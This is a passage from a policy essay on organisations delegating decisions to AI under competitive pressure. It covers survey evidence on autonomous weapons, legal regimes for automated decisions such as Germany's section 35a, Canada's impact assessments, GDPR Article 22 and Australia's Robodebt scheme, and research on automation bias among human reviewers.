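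The regulator could make this tactic less attractive by asking about a rule that would last longer than B's lead. It could also give more weight to B's vote, because a leader that supports a common rule gives up its own advantage, while a laggard may only want to remove a rival's.

Companies will also tailor their answers to the legal consequences. They will describe every delegation as considered if the law demands a considered choice, and many will say they had no alternative if it punishes forced delegation less. Vendors have reasons to say that customers need a product, and officials may be unable to check whether any of this is true. Some practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warned that a lack of technical expertise leaves the government dependent on companies' claims.

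### Records and the ability to go back

A company's internal records can show how it reached a decision, especially if they predate any investigation. A regulator would want the minutes of the meeting that approved the system, the test results, the launch timetable and any costings of alternatives, such as having the AI system advise loan officers who make the final decision. Evidence that the board costed several arrangements before choosing one would suggest a deliberate choice. Competitive pressure would be more likely if the board brought the launch forward a week after a competitor's announcement. A regulator would also look for deadlines like the one at Uber, which was pushing to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018.

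Records become less informative once companies know that regulators read them, because a lawyer can add three rejected alternatives to a board paper in an afternoon. People are more candid about their reasons when admitting to pressure carries no penalty. In the experiments with parents, a substantial share of those who would have banned AI in education wrote that they let their own child use it because they feared the child would fall behind.

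A regulator can more easily check whether a company could still make a decision without AI than why the company delegated it. For example, a regulator could ask a bank to have loan officers decide a week's applications without the AI system. If the bank no longer has enough officers who can do this, it has lost the choice, even if it originally delegated freely. One practitioner in the security survey worried about not knowing which human skills had atrophied and which backups AI had eliminated without anyone noticing.

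The result of this test is weak evidence of why a bank originally delegated. A bank could fail the drill because it studied its AI system carefully and was confident enough to dismiss its officers, while a bank that delegated out of fear could pass because it kept its officers in the hope of returning to human decisions.

### How support for autonomous weapons changes when rivals have them

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that a majority, including a majority of military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment that built on this survey. Most respondents who were given no context opposed the weapons, as most of Carpenter's had. Others first read a scenario, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or were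 more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz told a student newspaper, The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*), that moral qualms went away when people heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

Carpenter criticised the experiment in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. According to Horowitz, she objected that it was inappropriate to prime respondents when measuring the public's moral views, and that the scenarios all favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, but conceded that no scenario made them clearly worse. He also used a convenience sample, so the experiment is better evidence that opinions can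 change than of what the whole population thinks.

It is useful for a regulator to see whether people's answers change when a question mentions rivals, because the comparison is close to a counterfactual test. Later surveys found similar changes. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30% supported developing AI for warfare, but 45% did if adversaries were developing similar weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

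If nobody in the Gallup survey moved the other way, 14 of those 53 percentage points, or about a quarter of the eventual supporters, came from people who wanted the weapons only because other countries would have them. The rest may include people who would build the weapons whatever other countries did but would still prefer a ban on all countries having them, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that respondents became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they read that rivals or allies were already developing them. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. The parents responded similarly to news about their children's peers, which raised the price they would pay but left their support for a ban about the same.

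Opinion also depends on the weapon itself. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the American results, because the experiment didn't vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons. All these surveys measured the views of the public, who do not decide what armies buy.

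### What people would delegate without rivals

Surveys that don't mention competitors can give a regulator a baseline for how much people would delegate on the merits. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of everyday tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do them completely. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for professional work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People chose complete automation in 15% of cases and no automation in 16%.

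Trust in the AI agent was strongly associated with wanting more automation. People also wanted more automation when they expected to save money, and less when they feared it would make life less fulfilling. Many wanted the AI system to do much of the work while they stayed involved, although only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or the final say.

Respondents weren't asked what they would do if colleagues or competitors had already delegated, so their answers are a reasonable baseline, at least for people who, like them, already use AI and mostly like it. If a law firm's staff would hand over a moderate amount of their work but the firm has handed over nearly all of it, a regulator has reason to ask why. The gap wouldn't prove that competition was responsible, since the firm's owners may have different preferences than its staff.

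### Delegating to avoid responsibility

People also delegate decisions because they do not want to make them themselves. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant could leave in place a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers carried out one in ten of the choices. Participants could also hand the choice over, some to an AI system and others to another participant, without ever learning the outcome.

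Participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI system than when it was a person. The researchers had told them nothing about the system's approach, quality or training data, so they had no good reason to think it would choose well. Yet they rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjusted their beliefs to justify passing on the responsibility.

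Avoiding responsibility can also be profitable. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in the transfer, even though this made the experiment take much longer. They gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. More generous people, who might feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely to involve ChatGPT. These participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, but people who attributed more responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to use it.

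No participant in either study had a competitor, so all these delegations would count as freely chosen under the counterfactual test. They still were not deliberate, because deliberate delegation requires someone to weigh the alternatives. An official who lets an AI system reject benefit claims because refusing people is unpleasant might truthfully say that no rival influenced the decision. The official might also sincerely record that the system judges claims better than people do. A regulator would need to ask what evidence the official had for that belief before delegating, and who is now accountable for a wrongful refusal.

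### Are pressured choices still choices?

The distinction between chosen and forced delegation is useful even though every company is under some pressure from competitors, customers and creditors. It matters more for choosing a remedy than for assigning responsibility. A bank in the prisoner's dilemma can still keep its loan officers and accept a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so if it delegates, it should answer for the loans its system makes. But making the bank think harder about its decision would be a poor remedy, because it would not change the bank's payoffs.

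Researchers can also sometimes estimate how strong the pressure is. The parents would have paid something for the subscription even if only 20% of other teenagers used AI. They offered over 60% more if 80% did, so more than a third of that higher price depended on the additional users. A regulator could reasonably treat a delegation differently if nearly all of its appeal depended on what rivals did.

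Rivalry can also be a good reason to adopt something better. The banks that gain from delegating might never have examined the AI system if neither had feared the other. A regulator who treated every mention of a competitor in board minutes as evidence of force would penalise such banks. Obstructing a better system can also do harm, as when it delays safer vehicles. Asking whether the banks would support a common rule restricting delegation avoids this mistake, because both would vote against it. But their answer can change as the technology improves, so a vote taken when the system made bad loans is a poor guide once it makes good ones.

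The most serious difficulty concerns people outside the competition. Suppose the good system makes each bank better off by 1 because it turns away applicants whose circumstances take time to understand, and this leaves those applicants worse off by 3 in total. The banks gain 2 between them, so they would still oppose a common rule, even though the banks and applicants together are worse off. Similarly, in the social media experiments, students without a TikTok account would have paid $67 on average for the other participants to leave, more than twice as much as users would have paid.

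Competitors can also agree on restraint at other people's expense. Shops that cut prices to win each other's customers are in a prisoner's dilemma too, and they would welcome a rule against discounts, but their customers would not. Two banks that want to keep their loan officers may be trying to protect borrowers from bad decisions, or they may only want to avoid having to answer within the day. Borrowers don't vote in the banks' ballot, so a regulator has to consider their interests separately.

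## Which laws require a decision before a task is automated?

A regulator who asks a company why it delegated a decision two years ago has to rely on old records and fallible memories. Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by requiring someone to decide whether to delegate, and to record the reasons, before the system is used. They have mostly done this for government agencies, which generally need a legal basis for what they do to people.

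Some of these rules require prior authorisation, so an agency may not automate a decision until a named body approves. Others create reserved decisions, which only a human may make. Prior authorisation can interrupt a drift into automation. Reserving a decision removes the choice of whether to automate it, both for the organisation and for any competitors under the same law.

### Germany requires a law

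Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a federal agency to issue a decision about an individual entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An agency has discretion if the law lets it choose between outcomes, for example if it may order an owner to demolish an illegal garage but doesn't have to. It has a margin of judgement when it applies an open-ended standard and the courts largely defer to its assessment, as they do when examiners grade a candidate.

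In Germany, only parliament, or a ministry that parliament has allowed to make regulations, can authorise automation. German law lets a computer complete some procedures without an official, such as online vehicle registration. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, write that such automation could let civil servants concentrate on unusual cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy.

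Section 35a doesn't specify what lawmakers must consider before they give permission. The permission is public because it is a law, but the section doesn't require the agency to publish how its system works. If an agency automates without permission, its decisions are unlawful and a court can annul them. But the person affected has to object, usually within a month, or the decision normally stands.

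Section 35a doesn't govern tax or social security, which have their own provisions. The one for social security permits full automation unless something about a case calls for an official. A benefits office therefore doesn't need a separate law for each type of decision, even though its decisions can determine whether someone can pay the rent. Section 35a also covers only full automation, so an agency can avoid it by having an official click "approve" on every recommendation, even if the official has only formal authority.

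### Finland requires a formal decision by the agency

Finland changed its rules after its watchdogs objected to automation that had developed without rules for it. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax administration was making automated decisions without an adequate legal basis, and that it was unclear which officials were responsible for them. This was a constitutional problem because the Finnish constitution makes civil servants answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and no civil servant had made these decisions.

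Under rules that took effect on 1 May 2023, an authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration or a person has already given it that consideration. People must also write the decision rules in advance, based on the law. An agency could therefore automate a housing allowance that depends only on rent and income, but it could not refuse applicants using rules that a model learned from old case files.

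Before such a process starts, the authority must make a formal decision to introduce it, recording which matters it covers and who is responsible for it. It must document and test the rules, publish the decision, and tell people when it has decided their cases automatically. Unless it grants an application in full, it must also offer the applicant a free way to ask for reconsideration.

German lawmakers must permit automation separately for each procedure, except in fields such as tax and social security. Finland's parliament gave a general permission and left each authority to decide when to use it. This is quicker, but it lets the authority that expects to save money judge whether the conditions are met. Enforcement in Finland depends on general supervision by the ombudsman and the chancellor of justice, and on the liability of individual officials, who can face criminal charges for breaching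 their duties. This liability gives officials who must put their name to a process a good reason to read its rules first.

### Canada scores the risk

Canada's federal government relies on an instruction to its own departments instead of a statute. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that supports the committee of ministers overseeing government spending and management. The directive applies to systems that make administrative decisions about clients, or assessments related to those decisions, so it covers decision support as well as delegation.

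The senior official in charge of a programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into use. The assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The percentage of the 169 possible risk points that a system scores determines its level. The table gives the main consequences of each level under the 2023 version of the directive.

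| Level | Score | Outside experts who must review the system | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0–25% | None | The system may | Nobody |
| **II** | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | Nobody |
| **III** | 51–75% | At least one | A human | The deputy head, the department's top official |
| **IV** | 76–100% | At least two | A human | The Treasury Board |

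This version of Canada's directive thus combines prior authorisation with reserved decisions, but only for the two higher levels. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister should approve systems at Levels I and II as well. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the changes. Departments now also have to approve their assessments when they review and update them.

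The Treasury Board decides the consequences for departments that ignore the directive. These range from persuasive measures such as training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on a department's authority, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies for a 2022 consultation. At that time the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

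### A benefit system goes through the Canadian steps

A Canadian department that wants an AI system to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit must consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept, and complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that officials must give their reasons for automating, say whether they considered alternatives without automation, and choose from a list of consequences of not using the system. They also rate how easily the effects of a decision can be reversed, and say whether the department could carry on without the system during a long outage.

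If the answers add up to 90 points, the score is 53% of the maximum and the system is at Level III. The department must then have an outside expert review the system, and it must publish the review or a summary. It must also tell applicants that a system is involved, explain every refusal to the applicant, and train its staff. The deputy head must approve the launch. A human must make the final decision on each application, so the AI system can recommend a refusal but can't issue one.

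The department fills in the questionnaire again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built, and publishes the result. It must do so again if it changes the system significantly, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This helps guard against drift, but only if someone notices when several small changes add up to a significant one.

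The scoring has a weakness, however, because a department that earns at least 80% of the 75 points available for consultation and risk reduction can deduct 15% from its risk score. The disability system's 90 points would become 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. Under the 2023 version, the department would then no longer need the deputy head's approval or a human decision on each application. It could in effect gain permission to refuse disabled people benefits automatically by having good audit trails and privacy protection.

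Under the tool's instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question should pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about risk reduction, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that hasn't studied a danger can score lower than one that has.

Real assessments can also be much less thorough than the form suggests. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It does not decide who qualifies initially. The department had been generating about 300,000 of these recalculation tasks a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during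 the pandemic.

The system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. The directive requires no outside review, notice to claimants or approval at that level. The department described the system as partial automation that supports officers. Yet its purpose was to close the cases in which the model predicted no change, and officers check only a random sample of these unless a claimant gets in touch. The department has therefore delegated the decision to the model in the cases that officers don't check.

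The department reported that the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. It acknowledged that in the worst case, the model would wrongly close the claim of someone who was owed more money, but it rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as little or none. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a similar project to clear old claims justifies its low ratings on the grounds that the claims were old and the amounts too small to matter much. The amounts may not matter much to most people, but they can matter to someone without a job.

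The department said it had considered alternatives to automation. It wrote, in two sentences, that it preferred automation because the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases. It repeated those sentences word for word in answer to five other questions, including why the effects on people's rights would be small. The backlog was real, and using a model to sort it may well have been sensible, but the published assessment doesn't show that anyone compared the model with an alternative such as hiring temporary staff.

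### Decisions that EU law reserves for people

The European Union limits automated decisions in private companies as well as in government. Its earlier data protection directive already regulated them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended people's protection, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

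Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation can therefore usually go ahead without anyone's prior approval, as long as it can defend its choice later. If it can't, a regulator can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

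In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable under Article 22, because one calculated the score and the other refused the loan.

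The judgment closely fits Aghion and Tirole's distinction, because the bank had the formal authority to lend but the court looked at who had real authority. This approach is more demanding than section 35a, under which one official's click can be enough. A 2025 ruling by the same court also made hidden delegation harder to defend. Ísland.is' *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025) reports that organisations must tell people about the process and the rules actually applied in their case. If that would reveal trade secrets, the organisation must submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

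Public bodies have also presented automated systems as too minor to count as decision-makers. Britain's Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications and argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. *When Is a Decision Automated*, an article on fundamental rights, recounts that the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case against it. Sorting can still affect the result if one stream of applications gets closer scrutiny than another.

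The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps that organise work through algorithms, is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, even if the worker would consent to an automated decision, which Article 22 allows. The company must also give the worker written reasons. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It should help workers like the Uber drivers who went to court after the company deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic. The directive won't help much if companies hire people to confirm whatever the algorithm proposes, and evidence on human reviewers gives some reason to expect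 this.

Governments have been loosening the general rule. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, distinguishes between high-risk and low-risk situations (Duckmanton, *Automated Decision Making*). The government called the result a "more permissive framework" for significant decisions made solely by automated means (Wiggin, *Automated Decision-Making*). In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank would then find it easier to argue that it may automate loan refusals simply because it has chosen to run its lending that way.

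### Assessments before deployment in the EU

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and consult the regulator if it can't reduce the risk. It doesn't have to publish the assessment.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies and companies providing public services, for most kinds of high-risk system, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it will affect and what harm it could do. They must also set out what they will do if something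 goes wrong and how people will supervise the system.

The organisation then notifies a regulator of the results, but it doesn't need the regulator's permission. Public bodies, but not banks, must enter a summary in an EU database, where entries on policing and migration are not public. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of several other duties of organisations that use AI, but not for breaches of Article 27, so the consequences of those depend largely on national law.

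Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. For uses such as credit and benefits, it suggested a delay until December 2027 at the latest. The delay is easier to justify for manufacturers, who can't test a product against a standard that doesn't exist, than for a benefits office, which can list the people its system might harm without any technical standard.

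The assessment also does not have to address whether to automate at all. A city that plans to rank applicants for housing has to describe the risks of its AI system, but not why it wants the system or which alternatives it rejected. Article 27 therefore ensures that the city prepares to some extent for delegating decisions, but not that it chose deliberately to delegate them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage an agency can do by automating without a lawful basis. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals. The scheme divided each person's annual total evenly across the year, and people whose reported earnings didn't match the average had to explain the difference or face a debt.

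Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing and truthfully reported no income. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having hidden A$500 in every fortnight she received benefits. If she no longer had her old payslips, she could end up repaying money she had been entitled to.

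The scheme had formal permission to use a computer, but its calculation had no legal basis. Australian social security law had long allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treated those decisions as the head's own. But in 2014, before the scheme began, departmental lawyers had advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the proposal put to ministers nonetheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary, and that it didn't make the use of averaging clear.

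A general power to automate decisions, like Australia's, is therefore weak protection. Parliament had agreed that computers could make decisions, but it never considered averaging. If the scheme had needed a specific law, as section 35a would require for many German decisions, ministers would have had to defend averaging in parliament. A duty to publish the decision rules and the legal advice might also have exposed the problem. A duty to consult lawyers would not have been enough, because officials did consult them and the scheme still went ahead.

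In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It agreed to repay what it had collected and to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them.

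The Australian government introduced Robodebt, an automated system for recovering welfare debts, to cut spending, and expected to save more than A$1 billion. It faced no competition, since no other agency was going to take over its welfare claimants. Pressure to cut costs can thus discourage people from examining a decision even when they have no rival.

### How well do organisations comply?

Evidence from several countries suggests that organisations often skip these steps or don't realise that the rules apply to them. In Canada, departments had published only five impact assessments by the time of Bitar and colleagues' review, while a government briefing had counted more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because many of the projects didn't involve administrative decisions and the directive covered only systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020.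 Bitar and colleagues also point out that departments were busy with the pandemic and that some may not have known about the directive.

They found a clearer failure in the timing, as departments had published some assessments only after the systems were in use. The directive did not expressly forbid this at the time, but the 2023 version requires publication beforehand. The government has since started a public register of its AI systems. It assembled the first version partly from answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests, evidently because the published assessments alone did not give it enough information.

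The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government in 2024. It found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and that only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. Not all of these systems made decisions about people, and registration was not yet compulsory, so these findings are better evidence of how much organisations disclosed voluntarily than of whether they broke the law.

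Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the regulator's conclusion that many were probably making decisions solely by automated means without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but the finding is a good example of drift, because a company that doesn't know it has delegated a decision can't have chosen to. Such a company also won't look up the rules for delegating.

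Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. When researchers led by Lucas Wright checked the websites of 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools. The law also leaves employers to judge whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

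These records suggest that rules work poorly when the organisation that wants to automate also decides whether they apply. Germany's rule partly avoids this problem, because anyone can check whether a law permits a particular procedure. An inspector can also check fairly easily whether a Finnish agency has published a decision to introduce automation. It is much harder to check whether a person had a meaningful role in thousands of loan refusals.

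### Does anyone have to admit to pressure?

None of these rules requires an organisation to say when it delegated a decision because of competitors. Germany's section 35a covers legal permission, Finland's decision covers suitability and responsibility, and the EU's assessments cover necessity, risks and safeguards. A bank could complete the Article 27 assessment without mentioning that a competitor had introduced a similar system a month earlier.

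Canada's questionnaire comes closest, because it alone among these instruments requires officials to record their motives. Bitar and colleagues had found that departments did not always have a clear need for AI, and that its popularity as an innovation made it attractive. They recommended asking about the reasons for automation, and the government added some questions in 2023. Officials can now tick reasons that include a backlog, better decisions, lower costs, tasks that people could not do in a reasonable time, and innovative approaches. They can also report that a service would cost too much without the system. Departments can therefore declare cost pressure, and the Employment Insurance team did tick lower costs. Officials who automated a task because of rivalry would have to report that under "other".

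That omission makes sense for a benefits office, which has no competitors, but it would matter if a government used the form as a model for companies or armed forces. A regulator could add the counterfactual test and the question about a common rule to the form. Companies could lie in their answers, but a company that had told a regulator in writing that it would delegate whatever its rivals did might find it awkward to blame competitive pressure after an accident.

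A bank in the prisoner's dilemma could answer honestly, publish its assessment and still replace its loan officers, because the answer would not change its payoffs. By contrast, a ban on automatically closing workers' accounts requires every delivery platform under the directive to pay someone to make that decision, so none can lawfully undercut the others by leaving it to software.

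## Does requiring human oversight keep the choice in human hands?

A ban on automatically closing workers' accounts ensures that a person signs each decision. Many other rules do the same by letting an organisation use an AI system only if a human in the loop approves each action before the system takes it. If that person can't judge the cases, or doesn't, the organisation has delegated the decisions to the system without anyone having chosen to.

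### Why lawmakers turn to oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and ten of these concern risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term precisely.

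Green argues that oversight is popular because it looks like a compromise. Algorithms are supposed to be accurate and consistent, people can respond to unusual circumstances, and having a person review an algorithm's output seems to provide both benefits. A legislature can therefore permit a system without deciding whether the task is suitable for automation. Lawmakers rarely cite evidence that reviewers can do the job. Green doubts it because agencies adopt algorithms that outperform people in some respect and then ask the same people to check them, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

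### How a signature can hide a delegation

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. COMPAS is software that predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if the scores do change some sentences, someone should have decided whether software ought to have that influence.

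Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives because they had put the system into use. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), similarly warns that adding a human should not deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

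A caseworker can reject an AI system's individual recommendations but usually can't reject the system itself. A rule requiring human oversight may therefore make the caseworker responsible for a delegation that only the head of the agency had the authority to refuse.

### Do people notice when the system is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People show it when they follow the system's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning.

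In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise gave only partial protection. These figures don't show how often radiologists err in practice, because a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust.

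Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the image hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had finished testing and training.

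Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But switching was the right choice when the advice was correct, so these figures measure influence rather than error.

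A later study separated the two. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. As a share of all trials in those rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%.

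The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the experiment did not vary training, and the two groups took the test three years apart. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. Excessive distrust was therefore the more common mistake in this task.

Reviewers can also fail without deferring much to the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system's advice as the fair one's. According to the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, they largely ignored the advice. People who ignore advice keep control of the decision, but they can't be relied on to correct a discriminatory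 system, and their own biases still affect the result.

### What makes reviewers defer

People defer more when advice is hard to check. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for which figures counted. Similarly, an official reviewing benefit claims is more likely to notice a wrong date of birth than a misapplied rule.

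Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures than the others did but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Similarly, an agency that requires a written justification only for disagreement makes agreeing take less effort. Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though a larger one might have.

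The evidence is less clear on how much a system's early performance affects reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. But in Beck and colleagues' study, it made no difference whether the first three figures participants saw were all right or all wrong.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others. Hurried reviewers may therefore reject good recommendations as well as accept bad ones, and in either case they have less chance to judge the evidence.

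### How competition shortens each review

The time available for each case is easy to calculate:

seconds per case = 3,600 × reviewers × hours each spends reviewing per day ÷ cases per day

Suppose a bank has ten loan officers who each spend six hours a day checking an AI system's decisions, or 216,000 seconds a day in total. As the bank attracts more applications by answering faster, the officers have less time for each one.

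| Applications per day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 300 | 12 minutes |
| 1,200 | 3 minutes |
| 6,000 | 36 seconds |
| 21,600 | 10 seconds |

At 6,000 applications, an officer has less than 48 seconds to assess each borrower, which is how long Beck and colleagues' participants typically spent checking one figure in a table once they were used to the task. The bank would need 200 officers to keep spending 12 minutes on each application. A rival that kept only ten would save 190 salaries and still comply with a law that required only human approval. The banks would then be in a prisoner's dilemma over how carefully their officers review applications, even though neither bank could dismiss all its officers.

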